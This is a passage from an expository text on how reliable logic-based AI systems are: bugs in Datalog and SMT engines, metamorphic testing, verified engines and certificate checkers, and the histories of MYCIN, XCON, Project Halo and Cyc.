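Explicit rules are an advantage only if people can read them. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Unless someone can extract those rules as separate statements, a caseworker who questions a denial will have no rule to correct.

SNOMED CT supports the reply better, although no one person could know all of it either. Rector and colleagues traced its anomalies to their sources, changed what they took to be the root cause, and reran the classifier to confirm that the change had the intended effects and no others. In many cases they could not have found the cause without the classifier. Correcting a root error usually repaired similar errors elsewhere, because the classifier derived the new consequences. The study took less than three person-months with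 poorly integrated tools. They estimated that a small team whose members understood both medicine and description logic could check the whole core list thoroughly in under two years with better tools.

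## Does the software carry out the logic correctly?

The soundness proof covers a method on paper, but a hospital runs a program. When a doctor reads on her screen that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann, she relies on several pieces of software at once. Programmers call everything that has to work for a guarantee to hold the trusted base. For the prescribing system it includes:

- The loader, which reads the facts and rules from files. If it skips the last line of the allergy file, the engine may never receive Ann's allergy.
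- The inference engine, which applies the rules.
- The engine's optimisations, which rewrite rules or skip steps to save time.
- The compiler, which translates the engine's source code into machine instructions. Some engines also turn the user's rules into a C++ or Rust program and compile that.
- The display. If it cuts off a long list of unsafe drugs, the doctor won't see them all.

A fault in any of these can produce a wrong answer from true facts and true rules.

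### Where fast engines go wrong

Plain forward chaining takes little code, but it repeats a lot of work. Engines for Datalog, the language of Horn rules with a finite list of names, therefore use many shortcuts. In semi-naive evaluation, each round considers only combinations that include a new fact from the previous round. The magic-set transformation rewrites the rules so that the engine derives only facts relevant to the question. These shortcuts should leave the answers unchanged, but a programmer can easily get a special case wrong.

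Zhang, Wang and Rigger examined 222 problem reports for Soufflé, a mature and heavily optimised Datalog engine, in *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (2024). Wrong answers were the subject of 39 reports, and faulty optimisations caused 21 of those 39.

A tester can feed random rules and facts to an engine and see at once if it crashes, but she has to know the right answer to notice a wrong one. She could run the same rules on a second engine and compare the answers, though Datalog engines use different dialects and share only their core features.

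### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the engine twice. The tester makes a change to the rules or facts whose effect on the answer she can predict, and checks whether the second answer differs from the first in the predicted way. She doesn't need to know whether either answer is right. For the prescribing system, she could watch the list of drugs that may be given to each patient:

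| Change | What must happen to the list |
|---|---|
| Record another allergy for Ann | It shrinks or stays the same |
| Record another infection for Ann | It grows or stays the same |
| Add to rule 1 the condition that the drug belongs to some class | It stays the same |
| Add a rule that permits a drug if it is both unsafe and not unsafe for the patient | It stays the same |

The first prediction depends on counting negations. Adding an allergy can only add to what is unsafe, and "unsafe" follows a "not" in rule 2, so adding an allergy can only shrink the list of permitted drugs. If there were two negations between the allergy and the answer, they would cancel and the list could only grow. The third change is harmless because a drug that belongs to a particular class always belongs to some class.

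*Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines* (Mansur, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2021) was the first paper to apply this method to Datalog. Its tool, queryFuzz, mostly added, removed or altered single conditions in rules. *Dependency-Aware Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines* (Mansur, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2023) describes a second tool, DLSmith, which tracks negations through the whole set of rules, so it can also add facts and whole rules. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Deopt, compares an ordinary run with one in which the engine receives only one rule at a time, so it can't apply any optimisation that involves several rules.

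| Tool | Engines tested | New wrong-answer bugs | Confirmed by developers at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| queryFuzz | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| DLSmith | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Deopt | 4 | 13 | 6 |

Some of the bugs produced large errors. A query to μZ, the Datalog engine inside the Z3 solver, should have returned only the number 25. After queryFuzz repeated a condition without changing the query's logic, μZ returned every number from 7 to 63. In a test of Soufflé, two equivalent versions of a program gave 240 and 306 results, so at least one was wrong.

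DDlog returned an empty result because a counter overflowed. It stores each fact with the number of ways it has derived it, and it kept that number in 32 bits, which can represent only about 4.3 billion values. The theorems about Datalog don't cover this limit, and even a small program can exceed it. If a rule has five unrelated conditions and the engine can satisfy each in 100 ways, the same conclusion has 100^5, or 10 billion, derivations.

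Five of the eight bugs queryFuzz found in Soufflé were in the component that analyses and optimises rules. Another was in the translation to a lower-level language, and two were in a data structure for storing facts. One of the storage bugs had been there for at least a year and a half. Efforts to improve speed also seem to have caused several of the bugs DLSmith found. Four of its nine Soufflé bugs involved a special data structure for equivalence relations, and the developers said they had recently changed that structure's code to improve performance.

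Testers are still finding such errors. Gerbers (2026), in *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines*, generates many equivalent versions of a program at once and reports a previously unknown bug in the FlowLog engine.

These findings don't give the probability that a hospital's answer is wrong. The tools generate strange programs on purpose, and a bug that needs billions of derivations may never affect a prescribing system. The bug counts can't be used to rank the engines either, since Mansur and colleagues tested Soufflé for much longer than the other two in their first study. But the engines were mature, and their developers' tests had missed these bugs.

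Metamorphic testing can also miss serious errors. Suppose an engine ignores every "not". It permits amoxicillin for Ann despite her allergy. If the tester records a second allergy, the list stays the same, which is consistent with the prediction, so the test passes. The last change in the table would reveal the error, because without the "not", the new rule would permit every unsafe drug, including drugs that don't treat the patient's infection, and the list would grow. A tester therefore needs to try many kinds of change, and can't be sure she has thought of enough.

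### Solvers that handle arithmetic

Many verification tools depend on SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a formula combining logic with arithmetic or other theories can be true. To find out whether a knowledge base entails A, a user can run the solver on the knowledge base together with "not A". A follows if the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning the two can't be true together. If it returns "satisfiable", A doesn't follow, and the solver can produce a model, an assignment of values that makes the knowledge base true and A false.

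A wrong "unsatisfiable" would thus give the user a false theorem, while a wrong "satisfiable" would hide a true one. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports a wrong "satisfiable" from Z3, which also produced an invalid model. The formula mixed integer arithmetic with the cosine function. The developers quickly fixed the error, which was found in a six-month campaign with Typos, a fuzzer (a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs). The campaign led to 135 bug reports for many kinds of software, including about 20 each for Z3 and another leading solver, cvc5. It also found bugs in the compilers gcc, clang and rustc, so an engine's developers can't assume that the compiler is correct.

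These totals include crashes as well as wrong answers. All five cvc5 bugs that *ELFuzz* (2025) lists were crashes, endless loops or a faulty error message. Such bugs can be security holes, but they don't make the solver report a false statement as proved. A crash is safer for Ann than a wrong answer, as long as the rest of the prescribing system doesn't treat a missing answer as "not unsafe".

A solver that answers "satisfiable" can catch some of its own mistakes by putting the values from its model back into the formula. *Once4All* (2025), another fuzzing project, switches on the options in Z3 and cvc5 that do this. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check because there are no values to test, so the solver must supply a proof.

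### Proving the engine correct

Developers can go beyond testing and prove that an engine is correct for every input. They use a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, in which people write definitions, programs and proofs and the computer checks every step of the proofs. For a Datalog engine, the work has four stages:

1. Define what a set of facts and rules entails, for example as its least model.
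2. Write the engine as a function in the proof assistant's language.
3. Prove that every fact the function returns is in the least model, and that it returns every fact in the least model.
4. Compile the function and run it.

The third stage proves that the code itself, including its shortcuts and data structures, is sound and complete. It also checks the mathematics, which may be less secure than it looks. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) deals with the chase, a method for reasoning with rules that can assert the existence of new things. The method seems simple, but Gerlach notes that intuition about it can mislead and that researchers now find proofs in this field hard to verify.

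However, a verified engine is hard to make fast. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues report in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* that the few prototypes either can't handle as much data as optimised engines or cover only part of Datalog, and that the developers of a verified engine have to extend the proof whenever they add an optimisation. They suggest that a team could maintain both a fast engine and a verified one and test whether the two agree, but expect this to take significant effort.

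#### An engine without a proof

AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and its symbolic engine derives the consequences. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, points out that nobody has formally proved this engine sound, so users often need a human expert to review AlphaGeometry's solutions.

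The first version of the engine applies 75 deduction rules by forward chaining, much as a Datalog engine does. The rules are geometry theorems, such as Thales's theorem, that the developers entered by hand and the system takes as true. If a rule lacked a necessary condition, such as that two points be distinct, the engine could derive a false statement. A logician could call this an unsound engine or a false premise, depending on whether she counts the rules as part of the engine or of its knowledge base. Ordinary Python and C++ code performs the more basic logical steps, and that code has not been proved correct either.

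Bordg doesn't report any false deduction by AlphaGeometry, and the lack of a proof doesn't show that it has made one. He is also promoting an alternative, a logic whose soundness he has proved in Lean. He proposes to restate the geometric rules in this logic as assumptions and prove them later. Until someone proves them, users would still have to trust the 75 rules, but no longer the logic that combines them.

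### Checking every answer instead

The other remedy leaves the fast engine as it is and has a separate program check each derivation, which serves as a certificate for the answer. Tantow and colleagues wrote such a checker for Datalog and proved it correct in Lean. For Ann, the certificate would look like this:

| Line | Statement | Derived from lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AllergicTo(Ann, penicillins) | none |
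| 2 | InClass(amoxicillin, penicillins) | none |
| 3 | Unsafe(amoxicillin, Ann) | 1 and 2 |

The certificate doesn't name the rule behind line 3, so the checker has to find it:

1. It looks up lines 1 and 2 among the stored facts, because they don't cite any other lines.
2. For line 3, it looks for a rule that derives an "Unsafe" statement from an "AllergicTo" statement and an "InClass" statement, and finds rule 1.
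3. It matches the rule with the three lines. The conclusion requires *d* = amoxicillin and *p* = Ann, and line 1 adds *c* = penicillins. Line 2 agrees with these values.
4. It confirms that each line cites only earlier lines, and accepts.

If a faulty engine put Bea's name in line 3, the conclusion would require *p* = Bea, but line 1 would require *p* = Ann. No rule would match, so the checker would reject the certificate.

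The fourth step prevents circular arguments. Without it, a certificate could use the earlier pair of circular rules about degrees and graduates to show that Ann has a degree because she is a graduate, and that she is a graduate because she has a degree, even though no fact supports either line.

Tantow and colleagues proved in Lean that the checker accepts a derivation exactly when it is valid, and that the statements with valid derivations are exactly those in the least model. So if the checker accepts the certificate, the facts and rules entail the conclusion, even if the engine has bugs. Although the checker is small, making it fast enough took extra work. They stored derivations in hash maps and had to prove further properties of hash maps, and these proofs then became part of Lean's standard library.

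#### What checking costs

Tantow and colleagues tested the checker on a mid-range laptop with derivations from an engine called Nemo. In the most realistic test, Nemo took 7.8 seconds to derive over 1.8 million facts from the medical ontology GALEN. The checker then verified 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions about which categories fall under which others in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, depending on the certificate's format.

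The format matters much more when a derivation uses the same result repeatedly. A derivation written as a tree repeats the whole argument for a result every time it uses it. If each of 20 steps uses the previous one twice, the first step appears about a million (2^20) times. In a test of this kind, the tree was 313 megabytes and took the checker 16 seconds. A certificate that listed each result only once, as in Ann's table, was at most 16 kilobytes and took the checker less than a tenth of a second.

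These times don't include recording the derivations and converting them to the checker's format, so the total time is longer. Tantow and colleagues think that checking every conclusion may be impractical for large sets of facts and suggest checking a sample, except in critical applications. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions all pass, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all the conclusions are invalid, which still allows about 5,400 invalid ones among 1.8 million. A prescribing system can instead check each answer as it gives it, which takes little time because a doctor asks about one patient at a time.

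### Why "this does not follow" is harder to certify

A derivation shows that a conclusion follows, but no derivation can show that one doesn't. For that, a certificate has to describe a situation in which all the facts and rules are true and the conclusion is false. With Horn rules, the engine can supply the least model, the full set of facts it derived. The checker must then confirm three things:

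1. Every stored fact is in the set.
2. For every rule and every way of satisfying its conditions within the set, the conclusion is in the set too.
3. The statement in question is not in the set.

In the hospital with 5,000 allergic patients, each allergic to two 50-drug classes, the certificate showing that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann has three lines. A certificate of this kind showing that amoxicillin is not unsafe for Bea would list all the stored facts and half a million conclusions about which drugs are unsafe for which patients. A shorter certificate could leave out the other patients, but someone would have to prove that nothing about them affects the conclusion about Bea.

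Tantow and colleagues' program can make the second check, but they describe this part as a first version that lacks the optimisations needed for large models. The checker also doesn't support rules with negation, because a proof that uses "not" must refer to all the facts of a certain form instead of the few that lead to a conclusion. It could therefore certify that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann, but not that another drug may be given to her, since that answer depends on the "not" in rule 2. Some verified engines can handle stratified negation, the kind the prescribing system uses, but Tantow and colleagues knew of no certificate checker that could.

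This gap affects many of the bugs that testers have found. A checker would have rejected the extra numbers from μZ, because they have no valid derivation. It would have missed DDlog's empty result, because there were no conclusions to check. Zhang and colleagues describe another missing answer, in the engine CozoDB. A mistake in the code for semi-naive evaluation made a program return only one point in a network when it should have returned two. If the same mistake removed "unsafe" from the prescribing system's conclusions, rule 2 would permit the drug.

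### What remains outside the proof

In the tests with Nemo, the certificates didn't come with a separate list of stored facts, so the program accepted as a fact any line that cited no other line. A certificate that began with an invented allergy would have passed, even though the theorems about the checker are correct. Tantow and colleagues considered this acceptable for measuring speed but recommend an explicit list of facts for real use. Their method also doesn't check that the facts and rules are read correctly from their source files.

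Checkers can have bugs too. *count-catcher* (2026) compares programs that check certificates for the number of solutions to a logical formula. One program, cpog-check, reported a wrong number for seven certificates, while another, cpog-lean-check, was correct on every one.

Verified checkers still need a compiler. *PBLean* (2026), which deals with constraints on yes/no variables, proves its checker sound once in Lean and then runs it as compiled code. This is faster than having Lean construct a proof for every step, but the result also depends on the compiler. A related project, CakePB, uses CakeML to produce a standalone verified checker.

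*PBLean* also includes a proof that the original problem was translated correctly into the form the solver works on, so that the final theorem is about the original problem. If the translation is wrong, even a valid certificate proves something about a different problem. A hospital's developers could do the same for the loader by proving that it turns each row of the allergy table into exactly one fact about the right patient.

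## What happened when expert systems grew large?

A proof that an inference engine and its loader are correct holds whether the system has two rules or two million, but it doesn't show that the statements in the knowledge base are true. People have to write and check each statement, and replace it when the world changes, so their work increases as the knowledge base grows. There are records of this work from four projects: MYCIN, the computer-configuration program XCON, the chemistry systems of Project Halo, and Cyc.

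MYCIN attached certainty factors to its facts, and XCON was a production system, whose rules are instructions, so neither was purely logical. Their histories are evidence about large collections of rules, not about the theorems of deduction. The Halo systems and Cyc did answer questions by deduction, so their records are more direct evidence of how useful logic is in large systems.

### MYCIN against the specialists

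*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors at choosing drugs for meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. In the 1979 study, the judges were not told that a program was involved.

A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. The researchers summarised each case up to the point of treatment, ran MYCIN on the summaries, and gave them to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These eight people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The hospital's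 actual treatments served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which the researchers had put in random order and a standard format. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the specialist's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
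|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's prescriptions were acceptable in 65% of the ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists, but the best specialist was only two ratings behind. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, and the student's low score must have contributed to that, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. MYCIN seems to have done about as well as good specialists on ten cases. Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases the study's main limitation, though they ran the program on several hundred other cases and report that these confirmed its competence.

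No prescriber could have come close to 100%, because the judges disagreed with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the eight judges. The other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Adding the second drug to MYCIN's rule might have satisfied those four but displeased the others. Validation is difficult when experts share no single standard of what is right. Even the specialist with the lowest rating had chosen drugs that covered every treatable infection.

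MYCIN and the hospital's own doctors both covered every infection, but the doctors prescribed more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's performance mostly to its knowledge. Its rules covered more about meningitis than most physicians know, and once someone entered a rule about a rare disease, MYCIN applied it every time it was relevant. The rules were also up to date. In one case, the recommended treatment was a low dose of one antifungal drug combined with another, which doctors could then find only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN had it because someone had read the journals and entered it. Its score therefore depended on continual upkeep, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much work that took or report how many rules MYCIN had.

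The test was easier than practice in two ways. Doctors had already examined the patients and decided which findings belonged in the summaries, so MYCIN was not tested on errors such as a misfiled allergy. Every case was also meningitis, so the test could not expose failures outside the program's field, such as McCarthy's cholera example. Within that field, the state of medical knowledge, including disagreement among experts, limited the score, and there is no sign that the inference engine did.

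### XCON and the cost of change

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, let customers choose the parts of a VAX computer from a wide range. A typical system had about 90 parts, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Some orders combined parts that would not work together, and others left out something essential. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed production. Digital had tried several times to automate this work and failed.

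John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University solved the problem with a rule-based program called R1, which Digital renamed XCON. It took a purchase order, worked out what had to be added or replaced, and drew diagrams of how the parts fit together. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that Digital's factories had used it regularly since January 1980.

The program that Digital received in 1980 had about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, reports about 1,000 rules a year or so later and 2,500 when he wrote it in the early 1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that there were 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year.

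That is roughly 3,100 changed rules a year, or 12 every working day. If the programmers had made a mistake in only one change out of a hundred, they would have added about 31 faulty rules a year. In a production system, two rules that apply at the same moment can interfere with each other. As the system grew about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, the number of possible pairs grew 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer who changes a rule has to know which other rules it interacts with.

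#### Who could maintain it

Digital first gave the job of maintaining XCON to some of its own engineers. Most of them were not experts in artificial intelligence, and none knew OPS-4, the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. When Digital added a second system, XSEL, which helps sales staff put together an order, the XCON group had no time to maintain it. The company had to train more people, through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

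Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, but he also regards XCON as a clear success. Digital kept extending the program for years, which shows that the company had good reason to keep paying for it. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98% and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, and it isn't clear what counted as an accurate order. If the error rate was 2–5% throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained a mistake.

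#### The rewrite

In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway reports that it was becoming harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Soloway's paper assesses how much easier the new version might be to maintain. The paper is evidence of how serious the problem had become, but it can't be used to judge how well the rewrite worked because Digital was still writing the new version.

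Maintenance limited XCON, and a logic-based configurator would have needed some of the same maintenance. When Digital introduced a new disk drive, someone had to state which cabinets and cables it fit, and that would have been true in any language. Logical rules would have spared the programmers some of their other work, because what a set of Horn rules entails doesn't depend on the order in which the rules run. Soloway's 50% figure doesn't separate rules changed to reflect new or altered products from rules changed to repair the effects of other rules, so it doesn't show how much of the burden logic would have removed.

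### A chemistry exam for three deductive systems

Project Halo tested deductive reasoning systems on questions their developers had not seen. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, funded the project and had the long-term aim of building a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and use it to answer new questions. The first step was a six-month pilot, whose results appeared in 2004.

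Three teams took part: SRI International, a California research institute working with Boeing and the University of Texas; Cycorp, the company behind Cyc; and Ontoprise, a German firm. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages, containing nearly 100 chemical laws, from an introductory college chemistry textbook. The organisers had chosen these pages partly because they didn't require a program to understand diagrams or reason with uncertainty, so the test suited logic.

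The teams had to stop after four months, before they had completed the task. Vulcan then locked the systems on its own servers and released an exam of 100 new questions, half of them multiple-choice and half with several parts. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions from English into its own formal language, and a committee checked that the translations neither omitted nor added any material detail. Three chemistry professors marked the results as they would a student's exam, with separate marks for the answer and the explanation.

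Most of the professors gave each system more than 40% for correct answers. SRI came slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which came slightly ahead of Cycorp. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70% and Cycorp a little over 50%. If SRI's system had done equally well on the whole syllabus, it would have earned a 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The average student got 2.82. This comparison overstates the system's ability, since students, unlike the system, had to read the questions themselves, and the rest of the syllabus may be harder to put into logic than the chapters the organisers picked.

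Cycorp's score was lower partly because its system sometimes gave more than one answer to a multiple-choice question. The system first tried to prove one of the five options correct. If that failed, it tried to prove options wrong and returned all those it couldn't rule out. This is reasonable for a deductive system that can't narrow the answer down further, but the professors gave no credit for it.

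#### Where the points went

The organisers classified every point the systems lost. A common cause was what they called modelling, which meant that developers had represented something incorrectly, left out an assumption that chemists make, or stated a law at the wrong level of generality.

One question that defeated all three systems shows how this happens. It asks for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the answer is acceptable. Phenol's acid constant is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the concentration is 10⁻⁵. The usual textbook shortcut gives the concentration of hydrogen ions as the square root of the product of the two:

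√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which means a pH of about 7.4.

A pH above 7 is alkaline, so an acid can't have made the solution that way. The arithmetic is right. The trouble is that the shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, and in pure water their concentration is 10⁻⁷, more than the phenol appears to supply. With the water included, the calculation becomes

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, which means a pH of about 6.97.

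The solution is very slightly acidic, as expected. A rule that states the shortcut without the condition "only if the acid supplies far more hydrogen ions than the water" is false here, and a sound engine will derive a false conclusion from it. To answer the whole question, a system would also need to represent its method's assumptions, so that it could explain why the result was unreasonable.

Another question was about the difference between the small 3 in the formula HNO₃ and a large 3 in front of it. All three systems had the knowledge needed to work out the difference, but none had a procedure for doing so. An engine determines whether a particular statement follows from the knowledge base, or which names make a statement true, and "What is the difference?" doesn't provide a statement to derive. The systems lacked a method of reasoning, which neither soundness nor completeness would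 have supplied.

#### From textbook to knowledge base

Ontoprise's experience gives a rough measure of how much engineers miss when they encode a textbook, even after reading it carefully. Its engineers first encoded the text without looking at the 50 sample questions Vulcan had supplied, and the system could handle about 30% of them. They then revised the knowledge base until it could handle about 70%. Textbooks leave out a good deal of background that readers are expected to have, and the engineers discovered what was missing only when the system couldn't answer a question without it.

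SRI started from the questions and worked backward to the knowledge they required. It was also the only team that had chemists help write the knowledge base. Four chemists condensed the 70 pages into 35 pages of terms and laws, which the engineers encoded. The team also ran a large set of test cases every day. The other two teams later said they would use subject experts if they did it again. With only three teams, which also differed in software and strategy, the result can't show how much the chemists contributed, but the types of error fit the view that they helped.

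| Team | Content of the knowledge base | Time for the exam | Time for an improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | About 150 laws and 65 terms, plus part of an existing library | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Ontoprise | 345 axioms for answers and 138 rules for explanations | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | About 15,000 concepts, most of them from Cyc | Over 12 hours | About 27 hours |

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, but the team couldn't show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. SRI did markedly better than Cycorp on the last set of questions, some of which went beyond the syllabus and needed a little common sense, although the organisers had expected the extra knowledge to help there. The extra knowledge slowed Cycorp's system down, but its time in the exam is hard to compare with the others' because the server crashed and the system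 then ran until the time limit.

All three systems scored lower on explanations than on answers. They built the explanations from their derivations, as the supporters of logic recommend. Ontoprise and SRI had written English templates for the important rules, so their explanations could leave out routine steps. Cyc generated its English automatically, and some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The professors seldom found a mistake in them. One comment was that the calculations were "correct but once again buried". A reader has to find the doubtful premise in a derivation before she can reject it, and few readers will search a long derivation for it.

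Each team's work cost around $10,000 per page of the textbook, or about $700,000 for 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. The organisers said the cost had to fall considerably before a Digital Aristotle was viable. They planned a second phase in which scientists would enter knowledge themselves with little help from engineers. Upkeep was barely a factor because introductory chemistry changes far more slowly than Digital's product list. These systems were limited by their knowledge and the cost of writing it down. Deduction from that knowledge was more dependable, though it could be slow.

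### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because he thought programs failed for lack of common sense. Expert systems failed on problems at the edges of their fields, and language programs couldn't determine who "they" referred to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Lenat concluded that somebody had to write down what everyone knows, for example that you have to be awake to eat. He described Cyc as an expert system whose field is all everyday objects and actions.

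Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported on the first decade of the project, and Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, described it almost thirty years later:

| | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions written by hand | About 1 million | Tens of millions |
| Work | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Named contexts | Hundreds | About 10,000 |
| Special-purpose reasoners | 20 (in 1989) | More than 1,100 |

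The number of assertions is a poor measure of what Cyc covers. For ten thousand kinds of animals and plants, it would take about 50 million assertions to state separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair. Cyc's developers instead connected it to the biological classification and added one rule, which assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring" for this kind of reason.

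#### Microtheories

The statement "you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is true at a dinner party and false during heart surgery. In total darkness you can't see either. If one knowledge base contained all these statements without the conditions under which each holds, they would contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement can be deduced from a contradiction.

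The Cyc project first tried to make every assertion true regardless of context and put them all into one pool. It later gave this up and tagged each assertion with the contexts, or microtheories, in which it holds. Each microtheory has its own assumptions, such as that the people in it are more or less healthy and able to see, and that there is enough light. An assertion needs to be consistent only with the others that the engine uses with it. Cyc can therefore name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* microtheory and answer that there are none in the real world, without contradiction.

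Microtheories also make assertions shorter, so the engine reasons with them faster. In a microtheory for 2023, for example, no assertion has to begin with "in the year 2023". If a new assertion appears to contradict an old one, the software alerts the developer, who can work out the circumstances in which each is true and assign them to different microtheories.

The difficult cases involve several contexts. If P is true in one microtheory and "if P then Q" in another, the system needs a rule for where it may conclude Q. Lenat's answer is that the system can export an assertion to another microtheory if it also exports every assumption that the two microtheories don't share. This works as far as the developers have identified those assumptions. For example, exporting "you can see people's noses" with only the assumption "there is enough light" would be unsafe, because people might be wearing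 masks.

Dividing Cyc's knowledge base into microtheories doesn't prove that any of them is consistent. Cycorp can find and repair conflicts, but it has no general way to certify that a microtheory has none, because Cyc's language is at least as expressive as first-order logic.

#### Arguments instead of proofs

Cyc at first gave each assertion a numerical certainty, much as MYCIN did. According to Lenat, this became unmanageable as the project grew and dozens of people made up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Any two numbers can be compared, so each number a developer made up affected how that rule ranked against everyone else's. Builders of expert systems ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to let one rule narrowly override another. Cyc now treats almost every assertion as true unless there is evidence against it, and it can also contain statements such as "A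 is less likely than B".

When a user asks a question, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each possible answer and ranks them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, who lives in Vitoria, Spain. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, there is an argument for each language. Cyc ranks the more specific argument higher and answers Basque.

Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc's reasoning as "100% logically sound" but put the word "proof" in quotation marks, because the premises only usually hold. They say that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds. If such an argument rested on 100 premises that were each 99% probable, Adams's bound would guarantee nothing about the conclusion. Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong. Looking for counterarguments helps if the knowledge base contains the relevant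 exception.

#### A thousand reasoners and no general prover

Cyc's developers wanted a language in which they could write anything people say, including statements about beliefs and about other statements. They found no method that reasons quickly in such a language. In 1995 Lenat wrote that they "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency".

Cyc stores the same knowledge in several forms and has a special program, called a reasoner, for each common type of problem. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would go from the city to the state, the country, the planet and so on, one link at a time. One of Cyc's reasoners computes all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in a single step. Another solves quadratic equations, and a third balances chemical equations. When a question arrives, the reasoners that can make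 progress on it take turns until they solve it or run out of time.

Cyc kept a general theorem prover for questions that no special reasoner could handle. Lenat eventually noticed that it had timed out on more than a million questions in a row. Cycorp switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc's answers did not get worse, and the system sometimes ran a little faster.

Deduction itself was the limit here, more clearly than in the other three histories. In principle, the prover could have found derivations that the special reasoners missed, but in a knowledge base of this size, written in this language, it never finished in time, so its completeness had no practical value. Relying on special reasoners instead took more programming. When Cyc is too slow for a new task, the team shows its derivation to human experts, asks them how they avoid so many steps, and often writes another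 reasoner based on their answer.

Someone relying on a system with 1,100 reasoners also has to trust that each one is sound and that the different stored forms of an assertion agree, whereas a single inference engine needs only one soundness proof. If each reasoner independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, the chance that none of them did would be only about a third.

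#### Did it work?

Lenat and Marcus present Cyc as a working system with engineering solutions for each of 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explanation, deduction and handling exceptions. They say it can trace every step of an argument to its source. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, they write, Cyc looked for chains of causes that might link a genetic mutation to a patient's disease. Such a chain often leads to another prediction about the patient, such as a slightly raised vitamin level, which researchers can check in the records. They don't report how many of these predictions were right.

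Lenat's own forecasts provide much of the evidence for regarding Cyc as a failure. In the 1980s he expected that about a million handwritten axioms would be enough for Cyc to start learning more by reading and by machine learning from the mid-1990s. In 1995, with the million axioms in place, he wrote that this transition was near. In a 2023 paper that proposes combining Cyc with language models, Lenat and Marcus report that the knowledge base still consisted of tens of millions of assertions that people had written by hand, although with better tools. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, its understanding of language often not good enough, and its reasoning often not fast enough.

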